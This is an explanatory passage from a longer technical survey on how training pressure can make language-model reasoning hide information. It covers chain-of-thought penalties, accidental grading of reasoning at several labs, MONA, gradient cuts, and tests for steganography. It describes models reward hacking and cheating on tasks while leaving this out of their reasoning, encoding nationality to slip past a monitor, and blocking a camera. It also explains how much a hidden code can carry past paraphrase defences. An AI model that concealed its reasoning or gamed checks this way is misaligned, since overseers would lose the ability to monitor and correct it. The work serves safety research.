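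The polynomial result is weaker evidence than the others. A reader of the paper pointed out online that the unwanted behaviour in that task is writing out the expanded derivative, so if the derivative isn't in the reasoning, the behaviour hasn't occurred and there is nothing to conceal. The researchers agreed and now present the task as a case in which an output penalty greatly changed the kind of reasoning the model did. The terminal puzzle is therefore the only setting in which the model stopped mentioning in its reasoning something it was still doing, and in which the mitigations fixed this without loss.

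### How far the result extends

Some of the same researchers had published a preliminary version a few months earlier, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (Marks, Drori and colleagues, 2025). They trained Qwen3-4B on two puzzle tasks, one of them an earlier form of the terminal puzzle. Penalizing the phrase "ground truth" in the output nearly eliminated it from the reasoning, without reducing task performance. When separate models wrote the reasoning and the answer, the phrase returned to some degree in 5 of 10 runs. This mixed result is to be expected because separate models close only one of the two routes.

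The researcher Tomek Korbak commented that a penalty on a single word might just lower the weights that produce that word everywhere, and that this wouldn't work for more complicated kinds of concealment. The judge penalty had a similar effect without singling out a word, which partly addresses his concern.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, welcomed the note but listed several caveats. The cheating took little or no reasoning, so the model could cheat without writing any down. The experiment used only one task, so the model could adapt to it with very specific habits. The task was set up so that cheating was the only way to earn the reward. And the penalty was close to a penalty on the reasoning itself, because the judge read the model's explanation of each command with the command removed. Shah also questioned the size of the effect. With the judge, the penalty score on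 the reasoning fell from about 0.32 to 0.13, while the share of tasks solved fell by 11 percentage points. This might mean that concealment makes models perform worse, or that the penalty did reduce some of the bad behaviour.

Luke Marks accepted the caveats but reported a longer run of 40,000 episodes instead of 10,000. The score on the reasoning fell further, to 0.05, and the model solved 87 per cent of the tasks, more than the average of 82.6 per cent in the shorter runs. The loss in task performance may therefore shrink with longer training, though this was a single run. Marks added that the effect had not been hard to find, because the two penalized words were the first they tried and only the judge's instructions needed some adjustment.

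In their 2026 paper, Drori and colleagues address the objection about a single task but not the first objection, which they don't think they need to address. Their models could complete the task without writing down the reasoning they left out. The researchers consider this compatible with earlier work, which found that reasoning tends to stay informative when a model can't do the task without it.

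Later experiments tested whether the effect carries over to tasks outside the training. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions together with leaked information, such as a grader's scores. They told the models to ignore the leak but rewarded them for using it. The models trained on three kinds of question and were tested on a fourth, as well as on questions in which a user states a dangerous medical belief. After training that penalized only what the final summary revealed, the models still exploited the leaks in the new tasks, and a monitor found few signs of this in their reasoning.

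This result is worrying because a developer who checks the reasoning only on the training tasks would miss it. The published curves come from the clearest of four runs, though, so they show that such generalization can happen but not how often. The tasks also have the weakness Shah had pointed out, that a model can exploit a leaked answer without reasoning about it.

### Graders that saw the reasoning by accident

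In 2026, several companies found that they had accidentally scored reasoning text. Anthropic reported in April that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8 per cent of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In some cases the code included preference models, which score how good a response is, so the training would have put some direct pressure on the reasoning. Anthropic does not know how much this changed the final model, but considers some effect on its ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets plausible.

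The safety research organisation Redwood Research criticised Anthropic's procedures in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which counts two earlier incidents. In one, a separate error exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in less than 0.01 per cent of samples, mostly near the end of training. In the other, the reasoning of Claude Opus 4 was exposed because the company's priorities were unclear.

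Redwood's main complaint is that the largest error would have been easy to find. Someone who read the exact input to the reward code in 100 random episodes would very probably have caught it. If 8 per cent of episodes are affected, the chance that none of the 100 is affected is $0.92^{100}$, or about 0.02 per cent. The same check would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of catching the smaller error. An automated test could alter only the reasoning in a random episode and check whether the reward changes. Redwood guesses that a reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

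Redwood is less worried about these particular models than about what such mistakes imply. If a company can't be sure its training went as planned, it can't fully trust its safety assessments either, and this will matter more as AI systems do more of the development work. Redwood credits Anthropic for disclosing the errors and acknowledges that the company's safety case did not rely much on reading the models' reasoning.

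The same post praised OpenAI for apparently having avoided the problem. OpenAI then built a system to detect graders that could see a model's reasoning, and found some in past training runs. Its staff shared a draft of their findings with Redwood, which assessed them in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The affected grader had scored 1.5 per cent of the training samples for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

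OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have done much harm, for two main reasons. The graders' access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the rewards they gave, and OpenAI's own score for how well a monitor can detect behaviour from the reasoning stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. The company also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and found the same score, but did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

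Redwood Research mostly agreed. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. It rules out a large effect on the reasoning in general, but both measurements could have missed a narrow one. For example, if the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1 per cent of the affected samples, and the grader marked it down only in those samples, the model might learn to stop mentioning it while the average reward and the general score hardly changed. The reviewer put the chance that something like this had happened at roughly 3 per cent.

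Whether such weak pressure matters depends on the amount of training. The samples in this scenario would be 0.1 per cent of 1.5 per cent of the total, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) Redwood argues that frontier training runs are so large that even a tiny fraction could exceed the training in most published experiments on the subject. The corrected figure weakens this argument but doesn't refute it, because 15 in a million is still 150 million tokens in a run of ten trillion (the review's rough guess). OpenAI did deliberately score the reasoning in some experiments, and all but one of these used more affected samples than any released model had. But the experiments didn't test for rare admissions like the one in Redwood's scenario, which might disappear at a different rate from the properties OpenAI tested.

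A small training run at Google gave a much clearer result. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage about it from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The reward in this run could depend on the reasoning, and the run was not part of any production model. Google looked for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers didn't intend. During the run, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent, while words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

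That comparison makes direct pressure on the reasoning the likely cause, although it involves only one run of each kind. It also fits the DeepMind framework, since hacking was still rewarded while admitting it presumably was not. If the 26 per cent rise applies to the number of hacks, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, while the openly mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. So most of the change came from additional hacks that never appeared in the reasoning, rather than from the model hacking as before and no longer mentioning it.

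OpenAI's finding and Google's are compatible. OpenAI's graders gave nearly the same rewards with and without the reasoning, so they put little pressure on the reasoning. Google's run seems to have put a lot of pressure on one kind of admission.

These accidents may not be the main way training affects the reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that the accidents explain little of the difference. Greenblatt thinks a likelier cause is that Anthropic's models don't separate reasoning from output very sharply, so training on the output also affects the reasoning. That would be feedback spillover at full scale. Another possible cause, according to Redwood, is that developers partly train new models on text from older ones, so a flaw in one model's reasoning can pass to the next. Both could happen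 even if a company kept every grader away from the reasoning.

### Missing reasoning and encoded reasoning

Most of the effects described so far are omissions. The model reads the answer from the script, and its reasoning doesn't mention this. By the definition used for maps and concept values, nothing is hidden in such a text, because no later step could recover the missing information from it. That information is in the model's activations or in the question. In encoded reasoning, by contrast, the answer depends on information the text carries.

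The distinction affects how much a model can do unobserved. Anthropic argues that if a subject doesn't legibly appear in the reasoning text, the model probably isn't getting the benefit of written reasoning on that subject. Any thinking it does about the subject must happen within the computation behind a single token, or in parallel work that doesn't build on earlier written steps, which limits how sophisticated the thinking can be. This argument depends on the text not containing a hidden code. As evidence that it doesn't, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview solved mathematics problems equally well when a paraphrase replaced its reasoning. That result covers only one kind of task, and Anthropic accepts that some harmful behaviour, such as subtle deliberate underperformance, may not take much reasoning.

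Direct attempts to produce encoded reasoning have had mixed success. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) found that models can learn substitute wording when they are penalized for using certain words in reasoning they need for a task. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) found that models learn to hide a known message far more easily than they learn to reason in hidden form. Hidden reasoning is difficult but not impossible to train, and nobody has yet observed it in a production model.

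The policy gradient may partly explain this gap, though no experiment has isolated this cause. A model needs only a writing convention to hide a message it already has. Hidden reasoning also requires it to read its own earlier text by that convention and compute the next step, and a reward for the final answer arrives only if every step works. In the coin-toss example, the reward could reinforce a slight accidental bias, but a chain of ten hidden steps that each work 60 per cent of the time would succeed in only 0.6 per cent of attempts.

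Rewarding only the answer can also make a model's reasoning harder to read, even when the reasoning contains no hidden code. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that three models trained this way, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often mixed nonsensical phrases and stray foreign characters into their reasoning before giving coherent answers, and that Claude models' reasoning was more legible.

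OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can both increase a model's control over what its reasoning looks like. But rewards can also make reasoning easier to monitor, according to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026), which describes experiments that reward reasoning for being informative about the model's own output.

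## Where to stop the gradient and what that leaves open

A stop-gradient removes only the incentive that a later loss creates for an earlier stage. Developers can block the gradient from every later loss or just some, and the choice determines how much of the benefit of end-to-end training they keep. Information can still enter an intermediate state by routes that a stop-gradient doesn't affect.

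### Three ways to cut

Suppose four stages run in sequence, each with its own parameters and a loss on its output. These are the losses that train each stage:

| Where the gradient stops | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 4 |
| At every state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| After one further stage | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 4 | 4 |
| Before stage 4, for loss 4 only | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 3 | 4 |

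Stopping the gradient at every predicted state prevents a later stage's loss from training earlier stages. Detached rollouts and sequential concept training both do this. Later stages still adapt to earlier ones, because each learns to use whatever it receives to reduce its own loss.

If the gradient is cut after a fixed number of stages, only losses from nearby stages train each stage. This removes the direct reward for storing information that is useful only much later, but it doesn't limit how far a hidden signal can travel. For the ball whose velocity appears only once, a gradient through a single step would be enough to carry its direction through the whole rollout. The second step's loss rewards the first prediction for including the direction, the third step's loss rewards the second prediction for passing it on, and so on to the end.

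Stopping the gradient from only some losses makes sense when one loss distorts the state. Drori and colleagues, for example, kept an output penalty away from a language model's reasoning tokens. The task reward can still train the reasoning to improve the answer.

### Transformers trained without the gradient from later tokens

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested a cut at every state in transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer's computation at each token draws on its activations, or *hidden states*, at earlier ones. The error in predicting the 50th token therefore also trains what the network computes at the 10th. If $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters as the network uses them at token $i$, and $\ell_j$ for the loss at token $j$, the full gradient is

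$$\sum_i\sum_{j\ge i}\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial\theta_i}.$$

Their *myopic training* drops every term with $j > i$. The network receives the same earlier hidden states, but backpropagation treats them as constants.

The experiment measures how much a network depends on the incentive that cutting the gradient removes, although hidden states don't contain hidden information in the sense that maps do, because nobody reads them at face value. Earlier research had found that hidden states contain information about tokens several places ahead. This could be due to *pre-caching*, where the network computes something useless for the next token because a later prediction will need it, or to *breadcrumbs*, where the information that helps most now also happens to help later. Myopic training removes the incentive for pre-caching but leaves the breadcrumbs.

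Wu and colleagues first built a task that is hard without pre-caching. The network receives a sequence of random numbers $x_n$. At each position it usually has to return $x_n$, but with probability $p$ it has to return the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. A small network struggles to compute ten sines at once, but it can easily compute one at each position and store it, even though that sine doesn't help with the answer there. The table gives the error divided by $p$. A network that always answers zero scores 1.26.

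| Chance of having to return the sum | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The ordinary networks stored the sines in their hidden states, where linear probes could find them. The networks stored them even at $p = 0.01$, where the chance that a given sine is never needed is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90 per cent. The myopic networks did little better than always answering zero.

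Stopping the gradient did much less harm on ordinary language. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 4.6 million short texts. Its loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier hidden states had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of context, mostly from breadcrumbs.

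The gap grew with model size across the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned these models after ordinary training, so the result doesn't show what a large model would learn from myopic training alone.

A multiplication experiment by Wu and colleagues is more relevant to the problem of unreadable reasoning. They padded the numbers with extra zeros, which mean nothing to a reader but give the network more positions at which to compute. The padding made ordinary models more accurate, but the myopic model's accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers fell from 39 to 5 per cent. Training did not reward it for using the zeros to help with later digits, and the researchers think the longer input also made the relevant digits harder to find.

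Later work also finds that larger models prepare further ahead. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested five Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is…", where choosing "an" over "a" depends on already representing "accountant". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that representations suited to planning appear with scale in three model families, and *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that how far ahead a model prepares depends on the task. These experiments examine models after training, so they don't show which part of the gradient produced the plans.

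*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) responds to the same tension differently. It adds tokens so that a transformer can store information for later in one place and predict the next token in another. This resembles the separate channels that other researchers have proposed for maps and concepts.

### Shared weights and accidental information

The table of cuts assumed that each stage has its own parameters. But a transformer uses the same parameters at every token, and a weather model uses the same ones for every day of a forecast. Even with a stop-gradient on the state, a later loss can still change these shared parameters, which also changes the earlier computation.

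Even defining the cut involves a choice. A transformer multiplies an earlier hidden state by two sets of weights before using it. Wu and colleagues count those weights as part of the later computation, so the later loss still trains them.

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) measured how much shared weights matter. For a given hidden state, they split the gradient into the part that reaches it from the immediate prediction, the part from later predictions, and the part that changes the shared weights without passing through it. They could block the second part with myopic training and the third by using separate parameters for each half of a sequence.

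In one task, the first half of each sequence is random and the second half repeats whichever token has been most frequent. Tracking that token is useless during the first half. Networks with both routes blocked represented it least reliably in that half, and opening either route improved the representation. So a feature that is useful at one position can appear at another simply because the same weights operate at both.

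Rofin and colleagues then studied a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network also represents squares that have no effect on the next legal move. On the researchers' measure of influence, shared weights contributed between 2.9 and 9.9 to these representations (a 95 per cent interval), and later predictions contributed between 0.6 and 3.1. The interval for the immediate prediction included zero. A stop-gradient on this network's hidden states would therefore have left the larger influence, shared weights, in place.

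Using separate parameters closes this route, as when Drori and colleagues use one model for the reasoning and another for the answer. But it doesn't remove information that training never rewarded, such as the traces of odd and even digits in Mahinpei and colleagues' frozen concept predictor, or breadcrumbs, which are a more useful form of the same thing.

### Rewards on sampled steps: MONA

For sampled words or actions, where a stop-gradient does nothing, the developer has to change the reward instead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, do this for AI agents that act in several steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". For an action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$, the two kinds of training use

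$$\text{ordinary:}\ \Big(\sum_{j\ge i} r_j\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i), \qquad \text{MONA:}\ \big(r_i + r_i^A\big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i).$$

Ordinary training credits an action with every reward that follows. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward $r_i$ and the approval $r_i^A$, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without observing what actually happens. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look good to the overseer.

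The most relevant of the three tests concerns loan applications. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow matches the correct decision 70 per cent of the time, and nationality matches it every time.

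With ordinary training, the model scored higher than is possible without using nationality, and almost never triggered the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its performance dropped sharply. The rewritten texts signaled nationality through their descriptions of applicants' finances. They described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but an English applicant with the same figures as having "very little disposable income". With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

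Other readers can pick up a signal carried by tone alone, as in the similar experiment by Anwar and colleagues. But Farquhar and colleagues also paired the rewriting step with a decision-maker that did not learn. Early in ordinary training, the model's strategy needed little coordination between the two steps, but it later found a better strategy that did need coordination, which is closer to a private code.

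The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so mentioning nationality earned a reward. The model still encoded nationality instead of stating it, probably because it was already inclined not to mention it.

In another test, a model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code to pass them. With ordinary training, it wrote correct but trivially simple tests, and code that passed them but failed better ones. With MONA, it earned a lower reward in training but wrote better code. The last test, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it records a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Agents optimized over a long horizon learned to block it, but those trained with MONA didn't.

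These results depend on where the approval comes from. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the outcome as the approval for the rewritten text. The model again encoded nationality in its tone. The frozen copy could not adapt, but it still responded to tone. The approval then rewarded the rewriting step for using tone, because approval based on outcomes has the same effect as a later loss.

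MONA also has drawbacks. It gives up strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't foresee, such as "Move 37" by the Go program AlphaGo, which human experts first took for a blunder. It also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that just lists the expected outputs. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, for which they preferred better monitoring. But they warned that anyone who trains against a monitor with ordinary reinforcement learning should expect to tolerate encoded reasoning.

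The one follow-up on Camera Dropbox, Heath's (2026) *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, is only partly a replication. It reports that the agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of episodes under ordinary training and in none under MONA, but these figures come from data that the original team had released. The new experiments replaced the perfect overseer with a trained classifier. In the best run, the agent did not cheat, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent for the original MONA agent. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, while the original team trained for about a million. An agent that mostly fails at the task has had little chance to learn to cheat, so this result is weak evidence on whether learned approval is safe.

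### Selection among training runs

Developers often train several models and keep the best, and that choice can reward something that the gradient doesn't. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this with a learner that repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect against its own previous choice. Cooperating costs 0.5 now and brings 1 at the next step:

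| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Training counted only the immediate reward, which is always higher for defecting. Policy-gradient learners trained this way almost always defected, as intended.

The researchers then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step on average, and one that always defects earns −0.5. Learners that happened to cooperate therefore tended to survive, and in large populations they often took over, although each learner's own training still favoured defecting. More frequent copying made a takeover by cooperators more likely.

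This happened even when the outer loop compared learners on the reward from a single step. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to be receiving the benefit when the comparison is made.

Another of their tests is closer to a distorted intermediate state. A learner had to predict two random numbers, and the best prediction for both was 0. But predicting more than 0.5 for the second number made the first one easier to predict at the next step. Learners with the outer loop often gave the worse prediction and benefited later, while learners without it stayed near 0.

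Krueger and colleagues largely prevented this in the simple tests by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that when one learner gave up reward, a different one benefited. This did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where the outer loop improved accuracy but also made users' interests drift further.

The same could happen with concept classifiers. Suppose a developer trains 16 of them with a stop-gradient and keeps the one that names the most birds correctly. If they differ in how much accidental information their concept values carry, this choice will tend to favour the ones that carry the most. A single choice selects only weakly, since picking one of 16 conveys at most 4 bits about what lowers the later loss. It can pick out an accidental signal but can't build an elaborate code. Population-based training is more worrying because it repeats the choice many times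 and copies the parameters each time.

### The price of a cut in object detection

Object detectors draw a box around each object in an image. *Deformable DETR* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that refines its boxes over several layers. Each layer receives the previous layer's box and predicts a correction, and each corrected box has its own loss. The detector blocks the gradient between successive boxes to stabilise training.

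Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DINO*, let the gradient through one step, so that the loss on each box also trains the layer before. They call this "look forward twice". These are the average precision scores, out of 100, with and without it:

| Gradient between boxes | All objects | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 47.0 | 31.1 | 50.1 | 61.5 |
| Open for one step | 47.4 | 29.9 | 50.8 | 61.9 |

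Cutting the gradient lowered the overall score by 0.4 points but raised the score for small objects. Each set-up has only one score, so a difference this small could partly be chance. Full gradients made a much larger difference in List and colleagues' physics simulations.

It would be a mistake to take the extra 0.4 points as a sign of hidden information in the boxes. Leaving out a rescaling that keeps boxes inside the image, the prediction that DINO scores after layer $i+1$ is

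$$b_{i+1}^{\text{pred}} = b_i + \text{Layer}_{i+1}\big(\operatorname{sg}[b_i]\big).$$

The gradient from the later loss reaches $b_i$ only through the addition. It can push the earlier box towards a position that makes the sum correct, but the stop-gradient removes the next layer's Jacobian, the term that would encourage encoding extra information in the box's coordinates. The layers also pass each other features that nobody inspects, and these would be an easier place to store extra information.

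Zhang and colleagues suggest a more ordinary reason for the gain, that the improved box from a later layer helps correct the earlier one. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) disabled parts of trained detectors and found that what DINO learned is spread widely across its layers, which it attributes to look forward twice.

A gradient from a later loss can improve accuracy by making the intermediate state more accurate, by averaging out noise in the training data, or by leaving errors that the next stage can correct more easily. A hidden signal would also improve accuracy. Telling it apart from these other causes requires changing the state without changing its meaning and checking whether the later stage gets worse.

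### Choosing a cut

A developer can decide where to cut by asking four questions about the state, its readers and the later loss:

1. Does anyone need to read the state at face value? If not, a cut mainly costs accuracy, and the only good reason for it may be stability.
2. Would an accurate state contain everything that the later stages need? If so, a hidden signal has little to add, and full gradients are reasonable as long as a local loss also scores the state. If not, it's better to extend the state or add a labelled channel first. The later loss can then train the channel while a stop-gradient protects the readable part.
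3. Can a local loss or an overseer judge the state without using the later result? A cut leaves the stage with only this judgement to learn from, so a poor one produces a poor state.
4. How does the later loss reach the state? A stop-gradient is enough only for backpropagation through the state. Sampled text needs a change to its reward, shared weights may need separate networks, and a choice among training runs should take the quality of the state into account as well as the final score.

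A bird classifier with annotated concepts is a good candidate for stopping the gradient at the concepts and adding a separate channel for whatever the concept list leaves out. The choice is harder for CycleGAN. People read its maps, and an ordinary map can't show the roof details needed to reconstruct the photograph, so there is a strong reason to stop the gradient at the map. But the cycle loss also makes each map depend on its photograph, so a developer who wants to stop the gradient there first needs another way to judge whether a map is right, such as a set of matched photographs and maps.

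## Testing for hidden information and limiting it

The basic test for hidden information is to change an intermediate state in a way that keeps its ordinary meaning, run the later stage again, and measure how much worse it does. The change could be faint noise on a map, rounding of a concept value, or a paraphrase of a page of reasoning. If $T$ is the change, $g$ the later stage and $\ell$ the later loss, the test measures

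$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(T(z)))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(z))\big].$$

A large $\Delta$ means that the later stage depended on something that $T$ removed or altered. Adding invisible noise to CycleGAN's maps produced a large $\Delta$, while translating an autoencoder's descriptions into French produced a small one.

### Explaining a drop

Hidden information is only one possible cause of a drop. The later stage may do badly with any state in an unfamiliar form, even if the state still contains everything it needs. The change may also have removed real content, for example if a paraphrase leaves out a step of the argument.

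Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly from its own reasoning and 78 per cent from a paraphrase of it. Researchers can give the same texts to an independent model of similar ability, which has had no chance to learn a private code. If its accuracy falls from 80 to 76 per cent, the paraphrase probably removed real content worth about 4 points, which leaves 8 points of the first model's drop to explain. To check for fragility, researchers can train the first model on paraphrased reasoning for other questions, so that it gets used to the style, and test it again. If it now scores 86 per cent, fragility caused the 8-point loss. If it stays at 78, the paraphrase removed information that the first model could use and the independent one couldn't.

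When $\Delta$ is close to zero, the later stage didn't need what the change removed. A code might still have survived the change, or the state might contain hidden information useful for some other task. A tester can roughly limit how much a surviving code could contribute. If a paraphrase destroys at least a fifth of any code, and accuracy falls in proportion, a drop of 1 point means the whole code contributed at most 5 points of accuracy. But a code that repeats its message several times can lose much of its signal before accuracy falls.

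### Corrupting one value

The reverse test changes the meaning of a state but keeps its form. Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that a parcel weighs 68 kilograms, and it should add 10 for the crate to get the answer. The tester changes 68 to 88 and lets the model answer. If it answers 98, it used the written number. If it still answers 78, it may have recalculated the weight from the question, detected the mistake, or read the true weight from a hidden copy. The tester has to change every visible mention of the number, because otherwise the model could use one that was left unchanged.

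*Measuring faithfulness in chain of thought reasoning* (2023) describes an early test of this kind, in which one language model inserted mistakes into another's reasoning on eight multiple-choice tasks. The experiment that changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in an autoencoder's description used the same logic.

The two tests are more informative together:

| | Rewording does harm | Rewording does no harm |
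|---|---|---|
| The error propagates | The later stage uses the written value but also depends on the wording | The later stage uses the ordinary meaning |
| The error does not propagate | A hidden copy is possible | The later stage probably doesn't depend on the written value |

### How much a state can hold

The amount of information a state can hide depends on how many versions of it mean the same thing to a reader. If each of $N$ positions allows $k$ interchangeable values, the state can hold up to $N\log_2 k$ hidden bits.

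A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 brightness values. If each can stay the same or move one level up or down without anyone noticing, the capacity is

$$196{,}608 \times \log_2 3 \approx 312{,}000 \text{ bits},$$

or about 39 kilobytes, enough for a compressed photograph. A text of 500 tokens with one free binary choice at each, such as "big" or "large", holds 500 bits. Text is a much narrower channel because it has fewer positions, and because most words can't be replaced without changing the meaning or producing odd English.

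One bit per token is probably a high estimate of the hidden information. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) reports that a small chat model's answers to general requests averaged 783 bits of entropy and about 1,270 characters. At four characters per token, that is about 2.5 bits per token, which includes the choice of what to say as well as how to say it.

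But a few bits can be enough for some tasks. A decision to approve or refuse a loan takes only one bit, although redrawing a photograph takes thousands. Roger and Greenblatt demonstrated this by training GPT-3.5-Turbo to give political answers that matched the user's views. The user's biography revealed those views only indirectly, through a birth year and the user's opinion of the president elected when they were a certain age. When the model answered without reasoning, it matched the user's views 54 per cent of the time.

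The researchers then taught the model to begin with one of 18 bland sentences, each standing for a different election year. For example, "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand" stood for 1972. This choice carries at most $\log_2 18$, or about 4.2 bits, but it raised the match to 80 per cent. A model trained to begin with a random sentence from the same list did no better than one that answered directly, so the gain came from the code, not the extra words. The model learned the code from 2,000 examples, so the experiment shows that a small code can be useful but not that a model would invent one. In two of six runs, the model failed to use the code accurately.

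### Narrowing the channel

Most ways of limiting hidden information reduce the number of choices that can reach the later stage:

| Method | Effect on the channel | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Makes nearby values hard to tell apart | Stronger or repeated signals |
| Rounding | Leaves fewer possible values | Choices among the remaining values |
| Filtering | Removes one kind of detail | Signals in the detail that remains |
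| Paraphrase | Replaces the original wording | Choices of content |
| Length limit | Leaves fewer positions | Short messages |
| Open channel | Reduces the need for a hidden signal | Whatever the open channel does not cover |

These methods can break a code that the system has already learned if developers apply them only after training. If developers apply them during training, the system can adapt, for example by strengthening its signal when the noise is weak.

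Rounding concept values to yes or no can still leave room for hidden information. The bird classifier has 112 concepts, so the rounded values can hold up to 112 bits, and identifying one of 200 species takes only 7.6. With rounded values, the main protection is the concept loss, which penalizes the first stage for giving incorrect values.

A length limit leaves less room for a hidden code, but it also removes visible content. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues report that a length penalty cut the median reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from 886 tokens to 256 without reducing its accuracy. A judge model rated how much of the reasoning needed to reach the answer was in the text. This score fell from 0.89 to 0.74 out of 1, although the text was still easy to read.

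### Paraphrase as a defence

Roger and Greenblatt also measured how much hidden information survives a paraphrase. One program answered a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer. A language model paraphrased the answer, and a second program tried to recover the bits from the paraphrase. A judge model checked that neither the hiding nor the paraphrasing had made the answer much worse. The researchers wrote the hiding programs themselves and let them call language models, so that the hiding would be stronger than anything a model of the time was likely to develop by itself.

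Some of these programs hid many bits in an answer, but almost none got more than 2 bits through the paraphrase, which is about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. This result depends on how the paraphraser was set up. It received the question and kept only what was relevant to that question. In most tests it was also a weaker model than the writer, so that it would be less able to read a hidden message and preserve it.

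Answers that looked suspicious also had to count against the writer. Otherwise, the writer could hide a message as an invented acronym, which a paraphraser may mistake for a real one and copy. If the receiver and the paraphraser each independently recognise a message of $n$ bits with probability $q$, about $nq(1-q)$ bits get through on average. For $n = 30$ and $q = 1/2$, that is 7.5 bits.

Even at 3 bits per kilobyte, a 10,000-token reasoning text (about 40 kilobytes) could carry 120 hidden bits. Roger and Greenblatt therefore suggest paraphrasing at several points while the model is reasoning, so that only a few bits can pass from each part to the next. Paraphrasing barely reduced the quality of solutions to mathematics problems but made answers to general requests measurably worse. Roger and Greenblatt also expect difficulties with computer code, where a weak paraphraser may be unable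 to determine whether two instructions can be safely swapped.

Later tests have found little sign that models depend on exact wording in mathematics. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* (2025) trained a base model on paraphrased reasoning from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the trained model did about as well as the same base model trained on the original reasoning. Each model trained on the style it would use, so unfamiliar wording is not a concern. However, the result would be the same if the original reasoning contained a code that the base model failed to learn. Anthropic's paraphrase test of Claude Mythos Preview avoids this problem, because the model had to use paraphrases of its own reasoning.

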